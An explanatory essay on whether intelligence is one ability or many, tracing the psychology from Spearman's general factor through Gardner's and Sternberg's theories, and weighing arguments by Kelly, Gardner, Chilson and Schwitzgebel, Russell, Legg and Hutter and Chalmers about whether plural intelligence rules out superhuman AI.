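# Theories of multiple intelligences and the case against machine superintelligence

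## Theories of one intelligence and of many

Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether they can rank minds on a single scale, or whether people have several separate abilities that no single number can summarize. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now take the second view as a reason to think that no machine could be "smarter than humans", while others doubt that the structure of human ability matters to the question.

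Much of the psychological evidence concerns differences between people. Researchers give many people many tests and check whether the same people tend to do well on all of them. The results do not establish whether abilities are correlated in the same way across AI systems, or whether the pattern in people or in AI systems would limit what a machine could do.

### Correlation and the general factor

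The basic tool is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group. For example, five pupils might take a mathematics test and a French test, with an average mark of 6 on each.

| Pupil | Mathematics | Distance from average | French | Distance from average | Product of the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
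| B | 5 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The products add up to 8. The correlation is this total divided by a number calculated from the squared distances. These add up to 10 for mathematics and 10 for French, and the square root of 10 × 10 is 10, so the correlation is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8. It would be 1 if the French marks rose in a straight line with the mathematics marks, and −1 if they fell in a straight line as the mathematics marks rose. A correlation near 0 would mean that students with high marks in one subject had little tendency toward either high or low marks in the other.

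Adding two points to every pupil's French mark would leave the correlation at 0.8. A correlation depends only on how the pupils differ from one another, so it does not show how good the group as a whole is at French.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), applied this kind of calculation to schoolchildren. In a village school he tested how finely the 24 oldest children could tell apart pitches, shades and weights. He also collected three rankings of their intelligence, one for cleverness in school and two for common sense outside it. All nine correlations between the senses and the rankings were positive, and they averaged 0.38. At a boys' preparatory school he compared class rank in classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted for age, with pitch discrimination and a ranking of musical talent. Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, the fifteen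 correlations among these six measures ranged from 0.40 (pitch with music) to 0.83 (classics with French).

Scores on different ability tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Spearman also found that classics had the highest correlations with the other activities, followed by French, English and mathematics, and that the order was nearly the same when he compared each subject with pitch or with music. He concluded that every activity drew on one common function, in differing amounts, and also on something specific to itself. He estimated that the common part outweighed the specific part by 99 to 1 in classics and by 74 to 26 in mathematics, while the two were about equal in music.

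Later writers call the common part the general factor, or *g*. A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from a table of correlations, using a family of methods called factor analysis. The general factor is the one that all the tests in a battery share. It summarizes differences between people, whatever causes those differences. Spearman wrote of a common "function (or group of functions)" and put off the question of what it was, but he argued that the common element in the intelligence rankings was the same as the common element in the senses. This argument required a correction for measurement error that raised the village school's correlation from 0.38 to about 1. The claim was broad for a sample of 24 children, and Spearman himself wanted a "much vaster corroborative basis" before anyone accepted the general law.

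Spearman also had an answer for exceptions. He reported in a footnote that the best musician at the preparatory school did not rank high intellectually. He replied that a correlation indicates a limited tendency and even lets us predict how often people will depart from it.

### Thurstone's separate abilities

In *The Vectors of Mind*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone (1934) agreed with Spearman that "all mental tests are positively correlated" and that one conspicuous factor could therefore describe the results. But Spearman also had a statistical check for whether a single common factor was enough to explain a whole set of correlations, and Thurstone held that it usually was not. In his view, researchers who found one factor sufficient had chosen tests with only one thing in common or had thrown out the tests that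 did not fit.

This left the problem of which factor to call *g*. Several batteries might each pass Spearman's check with a different common factor, then fail it when combined. Thurstone's example was a set of twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman. The tests fell into two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual. Brown treated the perceptual cluster as *g* and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it would be just as logical to do the reverse.

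Thurstone compared the choice to describing a moving particle. A physicist can draw one arrow in the direction of motion or several arrows along fixed axes, and it is pointless to ask how many there "really" are. He allowed that one might find a central point among all the tests that correlated with every one of them, but he expected it to be useful for rough description and to have no deeper psychological or genetic meaning. For serious work he preferred to admit as many factors as were needed to describe the data.

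In his monograph *Primary mental abilities* (1938), Thurstone proposed separate abilities of this kind. The usual list has seven: spatial ability, verbal comprehension, word fluency, facility with numbers, inductive reasoning, memory and perceptual speed. New World Encyclopedia's *L. L. Thurstone* describes the seven as independent, a stronger claim than Thurstone made four years before the monograph, when he expected verbal, perceptual and arithmetical ability to be "distinct, though positively correlated". The difference matters for every later theory. Abilities could be distinct but correlated in the way that height and weight are, since tall people tend to be heavier.

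### Gardner's eight intelligences

A pluralist theory, in the sense used here, holds that human intelligence consists of several distinct abilities with no important general one. Psychologists have proposed many theories that divide intelligence. Edward Thorndike proposed three parts in 1920, and J. P. Guilford eventually arrived at 150 faculties. The best known is the theory of multiple intelligences, which the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner published in 1983 with seven "relatively autonomous" intelligences. He added an eighth, the naturalist, in the 1990s. The descriptions below follow *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter by Davis, Christodoulou, Seider and Gardner (2011).

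| Intelligence | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Understanding and producing spoken and written language | Writing a speech |
| Logical-mathematical | Calculation, proof and abstract problems | Finding the gap in a proof |
| Spatial | Recognizing and manipulating images, large or fine | Picturing a building from its plans |
| Musical | Producing, remembering and interpreting patterns of sound | Composing a symphony |
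| Bodily-kinesthetic | Using the body to make things or solve problems | Mastering the steps of a ballet |
| Naturalist | Telling apart plants, animals, rocks and weather patterns | Identifying a wild plant |
| Interpersonal | Understanding other people's moods, motives and intentions | Judging when an audience is ready for a joke |
| Intrapersonal | Understanding one's own moods, motives and intentions | Noticing one's own anger and putting off a decision |

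Gardner drew this list from his reading in neuroscience, evolutionary biology, anthropology and studies of prodigies and savants (people with one outstanding ability alongside serious disabilities), rather than from test scores. He judged each candidate intelligence against eight criteria. It should appear in relative isolation in some people, for instance after a stroke. It should have its own basis in the brain, its own course of development in childhood and some evolutionary history. It should have a core set of mental operations and be expressible in symbols, as language is in writing. Laboratory tasks should be able to separate it from other intelligences, and psychometric tests should provide some support for it.

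Under their criteria, Gardner and his coauthors reject cooking as a separate intelligence because it combines several others: a cook reads the recipe with linguistic intelligence, adjusts the quantities with logical-mathematical intelligence and chops with bodily-kinesthetic intelligence. They reject attention because it has no content of its own, whereas each intelligence works on a particular kind of material. Gardner has speculated about an existential intelligence for questions of life and death but has not added it to the list. The critic John White objected that a psychologist with another background would have chosen other criteria and so found other intelligences. Davis and colleagues defend the procedure as systematic but concede that deciding what counts as a separate intelligence is partly subjective.

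Gardner's two main claims are that all people have the full set of intelligences, except in cases of severe brain damage, and that no two people have exactly the same profile of strengths and weaknesses. He does not claim that everybody is gifted at something, although readers often take the theory that way. He holds that the intelligences are independent of one another, so strength in one is no reason to expect strength in the rest.

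Gardner qualifies even this denial. The intelligences are only "relatively" autonomous, and he accepts that *g* exists and is useful for some purposes. He complains that nobody has satisfactorily said what it is. He and his coauthors suggest that it may reflect speed, skill at following instructions, or the motivation to do well on artificial tasks. They also suggest testing the theory by checking whether the smaller abilities within one intelligence, such as rhythm and melody within music, correlate more with each other than with abilities from a different intelligence. This is a weak test of independence, because a psychologist who believes in a strong general factor, with spatial, verbal and other families of ability beneath it, would predict the same result.

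Emotional intelligence is skill in recognizing, understanding and managing one's own and other people's emotions. The Lumen Learning textbook *Intelligence and Creativity* presents it as a combination of Gardner's interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligences.

### Sternberg's three parts

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist then at Yale, started from a more practical complaint. *Smart, Smart, Stupid*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of an essay he published in 1996, opens with the brilliant student who succeeds in school and then fails in life. Sternberg's triarchic theory of 1985 divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts.

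Education Week (1995) explained the theory through three students. Alice had analytical intelligence. Barbara had creative intelligence, which helps a person cope with novelty. Celia was "street smart", meaning she adapted well to a new environment and worked out what people there expected of her.

One job can call for all three. A class raising money for a trip, for example, needs creative skill to think up an event that nobody at the school has tried, analytical skill to work out whether ticket sales would cover the rent of the hall, and practical skill to persuade the principal to allow the event and the parents to come. *Successful intelligence* gives a later version of Sternberg's theory, which adds wisdom, the skill of checking that one's knowledge serves a common good.

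Sternberg writes that conventional intelligence tests assess only "a narrow sampling" of the abilities that people need in school and in life. His claim, unlike Gardner's, is that IQ tests do not cover most of intelligence.

Either Gardner or Sternberg could be right while the other was wrong. If practical ability correlated 0.5 with IQ, practical and academic ability would not be independent, contrary to Gardner's picture. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people (the square of the correlation), so an IQ test would still miss much of what Sternberg cares about. If instead a battery had a good test for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and the eight sets of scores were unrelated, Gardner would be right about independence, but the battery would cover everything on his list.

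The two claims therefore need different evidence. Strong correlations among all eight intelligences would weaken Gardner's theory but have little effect on Sternberg's complaint about IQ tests. Evidence that creative and practical tests add nothing to what an IQ test already predicts would weaken that complaint more.

### What "superintelligence" means

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* emphasizes the words "virtually all domains". A chess program far stronger than any human player does not qualify, because its advantage is limited to chess. A human with sufficiently enhanced intelligence would qualify, because the definition is not limited to computers.

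Bostrom's definition already refers to many domains and does not require a single scale for comparing people and machines. It leaves some things to judgment, such as which domains are "of interest" and how many exceptions "virtually all" permits. Someone who accepts Gardner's list could count music and understanding other people among the domains, though the word "cognitive" may exclude part of what a dancer does.

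## Who argues from plural intelligence against superhuman AI

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to many domains, but his book also depicts intelligence as a single line rising from small animals to geniuses. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, attacked that line in his much-discussed 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Other writers have made similar arguments, though only some cite the psychologists, and Gardner himself expects far more of machines than Kelly does.

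### Kelly's essay

Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". He compares ranking minds along a single line to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, on which fish climb to reptiles and reptiles to mammals. Every species alive today has an equally long ancestry, so a biologist can place them all on the rim of a circle with none at the top. Kelly wants a similar picture of minds, in which each mind is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale.

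Kelly also claims that neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds, that cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that progress depends on more than intelligence. Much of this has little to do with plural intelligence. For instance, he points out that a brilliant machine studying disease would still have to wait for cells to grow, which would be true even if intelligence were a single quantity.

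Kelly does not mention Gardner, Sternberg or research with ability tests. For the human mind, he relies on a phrase from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described minds as societies of simpler parts. Kelly lists deduction, induction, symbolic reasoning, emotional intelligence, spatial logic and two kinds of memory among these parts. Some of them also appear in the psychologists' lists, but he offers no evidence that they are separate in people. His examples come instead from animals, such as the squirrel that remembers where it put thousands of acorns, and from machines, such as the calculator. These examples would still stand if psychologists showed that all human abilities rise and fall together.

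Other people made the link to psychology for Kelly. A critical reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy was titled *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. A commentator for The New Atlantis praised him for resisting "false reification", meaning treating intelligence as if it were one bounded thing.

Kelly also predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them to physical machines, which as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of minds because engineers always face trade-offs. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his claim about meaning, because it makes sense only if "better at everything" means something.

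Kelly's closing concession raises the same difficulty. He admits that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero, but a meaningless idea could not have a probability. The essay is more defensible if read as claiming that nobody yet has a good overall measure of intelligence and that all-round superiority is unlikely.

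### Chilson and Schwitzgebel on the single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They oppose what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. On this model, narrow AI, which does one kind of task, ranks low. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), often taken to mean a machine with about the range of a human mind, comes next, and superintelligence ranks above it. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence also depend on such a scale, since a graph of that growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

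Chilson and Schwitzgebel object mainly to the weights needed to give a mind one overall score. To produce such a score, a researcher would have to list the types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each and combine the results. They hold that for any such scheme there will be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different answer. Suppose a machine scores 9 at proving theorems and 3 at handling objects, while a person scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the machine averages 6 and the person 5.5. If handling objects counts double, the machine averages 5 and the person about 5.7, so the person scores higher.

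In their view, finding a real general capacity underlying performance in many domains would partly solve the problem, presumably because researchers could then measure that capacity instead of inventing weights. But they read Gardner's *Frames of Mind*, the 1983 book that introduced his theory, as showing that people are predisposed to a variety of specific intellectual operations and do not possess an all-purpose mechanism for handling information. They also credit him with observing "poor correlations" among human intellectual skills.

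The appeal to poor correlations is the weakest part of the paper. Spearman's school subjects all correlated positively, some strongly, and even Thurstone accepted that all mental tests do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote no figures that show otherwise. Their objection about weights is stronger because it does not depend on Gardner. They argue that even if IQ tests track some broader set of capacities in humans, that relation need not hold in a machine. Someone could accept a strong general factor in humans and still deny that it provides a scale for comparing humans with computers.

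They therefore reject the specific idea of a single linear scale of general intelligence that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, but they keep the idea of general intelligence itself. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. This definition allows some comparisons, such as their claim that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also accept that an AI system could have "outstanding general intelligence" while making mistakes no human would make.

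Some who argue from plural intelligence expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with occasional absurd errors even where it excels. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They do not think such errors prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. They also do not think a high score on an IQ test would show that a machine had broad abilities.

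The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AIs that far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think systems like these are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. They cite limits in data and optimization, and the difference between a computer's architecture and a brain's. These reasons are guesses about engineering, and they would be no stronger or weaker if human intelligence turned out to be a single ability.

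### Arguments that resemble the pluralist one

*AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020) reprints their 2017 essay, in which they argue that computers will never be smarter than their makers. They call the contrary belief "the Singularity". They list about twenty human characteristics they think a logic machine cannot have, including curiosity, imagination, intuition, humor, values and wisdom. The list resembles a theory of multiple intelligences, but none of the essay's 68 references is to Gardner, Sternberg or Daniel Goleman, the journalist who popularized emotional intelligence.

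They draw instead on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, on Hubert Dreyfus, an early philosophical critic of AI, and on Terrence Deacon, who holds that intelligence requires a sense of self. They argue that a computer without a self has no purposes, and therefore no curiosity, emotions or values. So all twenty characteristics depend on having a self. This is nearly the reverse of Gardner's view, in which a person can lose one intelligence and keep the others.

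Logan and Braga conclude that a machine without feelings could not take any initiative. They cite a patient who lost the capacity for emotion through damage to the front of the brain. He kept his knowledge but could no longer make decisions or act. Researchers on emotional intelligence are concerned with a skill, and whether a system could have that skill without feelings is a separate question.

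Logan and Braga's essay is also inconsistent. They write that comparing human with machine intelligence is like comparing apples and oranges, so neither is greater, but they also say that machine intelligence can never exceed human intelligence, which is a ranking. They concede that they chose their characteristics subjectively, and they say they wrote partly because they feared that people would lower the standard for intelligence until machines met it. Much of their argument is about which qualities should count as intelligence. Oddly, they count Kelly among their opponents, because he had suggested elsewhere that physicists would probably need nonhuman intelligences to explain dark matter. They reply that he overlooked imagination.

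Gardner's theory does appear by name in *AI and Kinesthetic Intelligence* (Keinanen, 2025), an essay on a website devoted to the theory. Mia Keinanen, a former professional dancer who took her doctorate with Gardner, suggests changing the theory to make bodily-kinesthetic intelligence necessary for the others. As evidence, she cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI can solve hard intellectual problems while its physical skills lag behind a child's.

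This would be a large change, because the intelligences would no longer be relatively autonomous if seven of them depended on the eighth. The idea doesn't rule out superhuman machines either, since an engineer could give an AI a body. Keinanen discusses a company, 1X, that builds humanoid robots because it believes general intelligence must come from contact with the physical world, and she writes that such robots "may one day outshine us". She doubts whether an audience would feel a flawless robot's dancing the way it feels a person's.

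### What Gardner expects of machines

Gardner was trying to replace a single IQ score with several intelligences when he developed his theory. He told the education writer Rick Hess in the interview *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI* (2026) that when he first presented it, he never thought to consider how human and computational cognition were related.

He has since applied the theory to machines directly. Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura (2024), in *Who Owns Intelligence?*, took AI through the list of eight. They thought the case clearest for linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence, where they judged that large language models (systems like ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text) perform as well as people or better. They also held that suitably trained systems can show four more:

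- musical intelligence, by recognizing pieces and composing new ones in a distinctive style;
- spatial intelligence, by mastering chess and Go or finding a way across complex terrain;
- bodily-kinesthetic intelligence, by playing instruments, handling objects of different shapes and competing in athletic events;
- naturalist intelligence, by sorting plants, animals and manufactured products into their kinds.

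These are examples, not measurements, and some are weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for instance, use chess programs to illustrate skill that carries over to nothing else, and remark that the cleverest of them could not find its way to city hall. But a person with high spatial intelligence, as Gardner describes it, should be good at both chess and navigation.

The three authors are more cautious about the two personal intelligences. They grant that programs already do well in exercises involving diplomacy, selling and therapy, which in a person would count as interpersonal intelligence. But they question whether a response means the same thing when no felt experience lies behind it. They also suggest that attributing self-understanding, or intrapersonal intelligence, to a program may be a "category error". A program might appear to understand itself without doing so, as an actor can play misery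 without being miserable.

They connect this doubt with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows only English sits in a room, receives questions in Chinese, and hands back sensible Chinese answers by following English instructions for matching one set of cards with another. Searle says nobody in this situation understands Chinese. Gardner and his coauthors leave the question open, noting that many scholars disagree with Searle. But their doubt is about what goes on inside a machine, while Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance. A system that answered every question about people's motives better than any human would meet that definition in this domain, whether or not it felt anything.

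Gardner and colleagues say that, judged purely by behavior, present systems are more intelligent than humans. They expect machines eventually to exhibit "the full gamut" of human, animal and plant intelligences, and possibly others that people cannot imagine. They give little argument for this forecast beyond the speed of recent progress. Still, Gardner proposed the best-known pluralist theory, and the forecast is the opposite of what Kelly infers from plurality.

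Gardner has since gone further, writing in *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet* (2026) of the "very real likelihood" of AGI, by which he means systems "smarter than human beings" and perhaps smarter than the whole human community. He thus uses the phrase that Kelly calls meaningless. In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, he said he was using his theory to try to understand computational systems and that IQ tests now seemed to be "period pieces". He takes the plurality of intelligence to mean that an IQ test captures too little of what machines can do, not that there is a limit on what they can do.

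Gardner does want to reserve some things for people. At a Harvard forum in September 2025, covered in the Harvard Gazette article *How AI could radically change schools by 2050*, he predicted that AI would do most cognitive work so well that doing it would be "optional" for people. He was thinking of a different list, from a book about education, of five kinds of mind that schools should develop. The disciplined mind masters a subject, the synthesizing mind puts ideas together and the creating mind produces something new. Gardner thinks AI may take over all three, though people could still pursue them for pleasure. He would not hand over the respectful mind, which deals with other people, or the ethical mind, which deals with hard questions of citizenship and work.

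Gardner does not separate his two reasons for that exception. In the essay on the fate of the species, he says that social, ethical and moral life "cannot and should not" pass to any artificial entity, however smart or "perhaps even how wise" it seems. If people should refuse to let even a wise machine decide for them, the objection is to its authority rather than its ability.

### What Sternberg fears for people

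Gardner thinks Sternberg's theory complements his own, because his eight intelligences are mental abilities and Sternberg describes how people use them. For example, a person can use linguistic intelligence to analyze a poem, write one or choose a greeting card.

Sternberg's writing on AI is mostly about harm to human skills. In *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence* (2024), he argued that mental skills decay without exercise, so people who let AI do their creative work risk losing their creativity. He warned that they may not notice the loss, because they may also come to accept mediocre work as good or regard a machine's product as their own.

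Preiss and Sternberg (2025), in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, call this danger "cognitive deskilling". They want schools to cultivate analytical, creative and ethical reasoning, which they describe as "uniquely human". In the theorists' writing about AI, this phrase comes closest to a claim that machines lack part of intelligence. It is hard to reconcile with the judgment of Gardner and his colleagues that language models already match or beat people at logic and mathematics, and with Preiss and Sternberg's own worry that AI is automating tasks central to intellectual and creative development. In any case, machines could later acquire skills that only humans have today, and Preiss and Sternberg's proposal is about what schools should teach.

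### The argument in numbered steps

The pluralist argument is easier to examine with its premises apart:

1. Human intelligence consists of several distinct abilities, with no important general one.
2. Where intelligence consists of several distinct abilities, there is no single, non-arbitrary scale of intelligence.
3. Without such a scale, no mind can be smarter overall than another.
4. The intelligence of machines is also plural, so the same holds when people compare machines with humans.
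5. Therefore no machine can be smarter overall than humans.

Kelly comes closest to accepting the whole argument, although he does not draw on the psychology for the first premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take that premise from Gardner and support the second with their argument about weights. They also advise against trying to say which type of entity is "actually smarter". But they consider a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything improbable rather than contradictory, so they do not use the conclusion to rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Logan and Braga hardly need the argument, because they think machines lack the sense of self that human intelligence depends on.

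Gardner accepts the first two premises for people. In *Multiple Intelligences and Multiple Successes* (2024), he wrote that it is a mistake to think everyone can be ranked on a single intelligence, and that researchers should be able, at least in principle, to measure a person's strength in each intelligence. He has not applied the third premise to machines. He writes that AGI would be smarter than human beings, which contradicts the conclusion others have drawn from a theory like his.

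## Whether many abilities rule out "smarter than humans"

One mind could be smarter overall than another even if the first two premises of the pluralist argument are true. Those premises are that human intelligence consists of several distinct abilities, and that nobody can combine them into one score without making arbitrary choices. The computer scientist Ed Felten gave an example from baseball in his reply to Kelly on the Princeton CITP blog. A center fielder has to run, throw and hit well, and these are different skills. Every center fielder in the major leagues is vastly better at the job than Felten because each of them beats him by far at every one of these skills, so nobody has to decide how much throwing is worth compared with hitting.

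### Better at every ability

Felten's example is a case of dominance, in which one system is at least as good as another in every ability and better in at least one. Checking for dominance requires only ranking the systems within each ability. Kelly has little reason to object to such rankings, since his essay on The Technium describes each mode of thinking as a continuum.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave much the same answer in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage that also appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He accepts much of Kelly's argument. One person may have more spatial intelligence than another but less social intelligence, and Russell thinks it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine. But he argues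 that a machine could exceed people in all the relevant dimensions, and would then be smarter than a human even by Kelly's standards.

Dominance also settles how two systems rank on a composite score, which is one number made by weighting and adding several ability scores. Call the systems X and Y, with scores x₁, x₂ and so on for X and y₁, y₂ and so on for Y. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative, X's composite minus Y's composite is

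w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ).

If X is at least as good as Y in every ability, no term in this sum is negative, so X cannot rank below Y. If X is worse in even one ability, a critic can rank it below Y by putting all the weight on that ability. X therefore ranks at least as high as Y under every set of non-negative weights if and only if it is at least as good in every ability.

The invented scores below, out of 10, compare a person with two AI systems.

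| | Person | Uneven AI | Dominant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Spatial reasoning | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Understanding people | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Physical skill | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Average, equal weights | 6.4 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Average, language and mathematics count double | 6.1 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Average, people and physical skill count double | 6.7 | 5.9 | 8.3 |

When all abilities count equally, the uneven AI is slightly ahead of the person. It is well ahead when language and mathematics count double, and behind when understanding people and physical skill count double. The dominant AI is ahead under all three weightings. The weighting least favorable to it counts only physical skill, and then it ties with the person at 8.

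Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider a more complicated score, which would stay low if a system was incompetent at some important type of task, however well it did on others. A dominant AI would still score at least as high as the person on this measure, and on any other that never falls when an ability improves. Their objection to weights is a good reason to distrust an overall ranking of the uneven AI and the person, but it doesn't affect the ranking of the dominant AI.

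A reader commenting on Felten's post raised a different problem. Everyone knows more or less what the component skills of a center fielder are, but the reader asked whether we understand intelligence as well. Dominance depends on a list of abilities, and each ability added to the list makes dominance harder to achieve.

If the list includes every conceivable task, no agent can dominate another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for the set of all tasks that could be written as a computer program. For any agent, even a foolish one, there is some task where it scores well by acting as it does and a rival scores badly by acting differently. For example, a game might give points to a player who never moves and none to anyone who does. An agent that did nothing would beat every human at this game, so no human dominates it.

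If being smarter requires dominance across all abilities, a person is not smarter than a stone. People who say a person is smarter have a shorter list of abilities in mind. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also limits the list, to "domains of interest". His phrase "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, which also makes the definition easier to satisfy than dominance.

### What correlation adds

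Correlations between human abilities affect how often one person beats another at all of them. Suppose we compare two randomly chosen people on eight abilities, each with normally distributed scores. If the abilities are independent, the first person has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the second at each one, so the chance of winning all eight is (1/2)^8, or 1/256.

Now suppose that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. This happens if each score is the sum of two independent and equally variable parts, one shared by all eight abilities and one specific to each ability. The first person wins at an ability if their lead in the shared part is larger than the second person's lead in the specific part (either lead can be negative). To win at all eight, the first person needs a shared lead larger than each of the second person's eight specific leads. These nine leads are independent and have the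 same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the first person's chance of winning at all eight is 1/9.

The difference grows with the number of abilities. For twenty abilities, the chance that a given person is better than another at all of them is less than one in a million if the abilities are independent and 1/21 if every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. A positive manifold therefore makes it far more common for one person to be better than another at everything, though still not the normal case. With eight abilities correlated at 0.5, neither person is better at everything in seven pairs of people out of nine.

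These odds apply to two people from the same population, and an AI system is not a random member of the human population. Suppose a system scored three standard deviations above the human average in each of eight abilities. About 1 person in 740 reaches that level in any one ability, so the system would beat about 98.9% of people at all eight even if the abilities were independent in people. To beat everybody at all eight, it would have to outscore the best person at each ability, who might be a different person each time. A system with a large enough lead in every ability would do this however the abilities are correlated in people.

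Therefore, even if Gardner is entirely right that human intelligences are independent, a machine that outperforms humans in all of them is no less possible. If he were wrong, and human abilities were closely correlated, engineers would still have to build a machine that outperforms humans in each one.

### One scale without a general factor

A single scale of intelligence does not require a general factor either. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to the definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use. They then turned it into a formula for one number:

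Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions and sends it rewards. A simple environment might be a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward for each correct guess. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Σ adds up the products over all computable environments.

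Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would do extremely well at chess but can do nothing else. Chess is complex enough to carry little weight, so Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

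This calculation doesn't require agents that do well in one environment to do well in others. Each agent would still have a score even if performance in different environments were completely uncorrelated.

The weak point of Legg and Hutter's measure is its weights, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In their example, a person taking a test must give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. A complicated formula fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an intelligent person answers 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity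 of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the theoretical computer that runs the program. Legg and Hutter admitted that using a different computer could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the computer was simple.

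In later, much less reassuring work, Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action leads to either the maximum reward forever or no reward forever. Someone can choose weights that make this environment count for 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to take the right first action then scores above 0.999, and one that takes the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. With suitable weights, even an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

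They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They regard the computers in their proofs as unnatural, but say nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones. So minds with many unrelated abilities can be put on one scale, but Legg and Hutter have not shown how to do it without an arbitrary choice. Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no program can work out K for every environment.

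### Self-improvement without a measure of intelligence

Some forecasts of superintelligence appear to require that intelligence be a single quantity, because they describe intelligence producing more intelligence. In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of an article he published in 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument in three premises. The first is that AI will reach the human level within centuries. The second is that AI will surpass that level within decades of reaching it. The third is that, within further decades, AI will be as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. Each premise holds unless something intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the next system.

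In 2010 Chalmers also gave a version for people who doubt that intelligence is one thing. It refers to two abilities, G and H. G could be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning that people care about. The argument needs three assumptions:

- people can create a system with more of G than they have themselves;
- an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G;
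- a large enough increase in G brings an increase in H.

Suppose engineers build a system that is 10% better at programming than they are, and each system can build another that is 10% better than itself. After 50 rounds, the latest system would be about 117 times as good as the engineers, assuming that ratios of programming skill are meaningful. H would rise along with G without anyone having to measure intelligence.

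The relevant correlation is between G and H in the systems that engineers build, and it need hold only within one type of system. Chalmers treats its extent as an open question. He suspects that enough abilities will be correlated with G to make an explosion interesting, but admits that an ability like wisdom may not increase with G as readily as calculation does. If H did not increase with G, the result could be a system that programs brilliantly but has few other strengths.

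The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise would be too human-centered. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so the conclusion would still be important. His answer seems right, and the version of the argument with G and H avoids most of the problem anyway.

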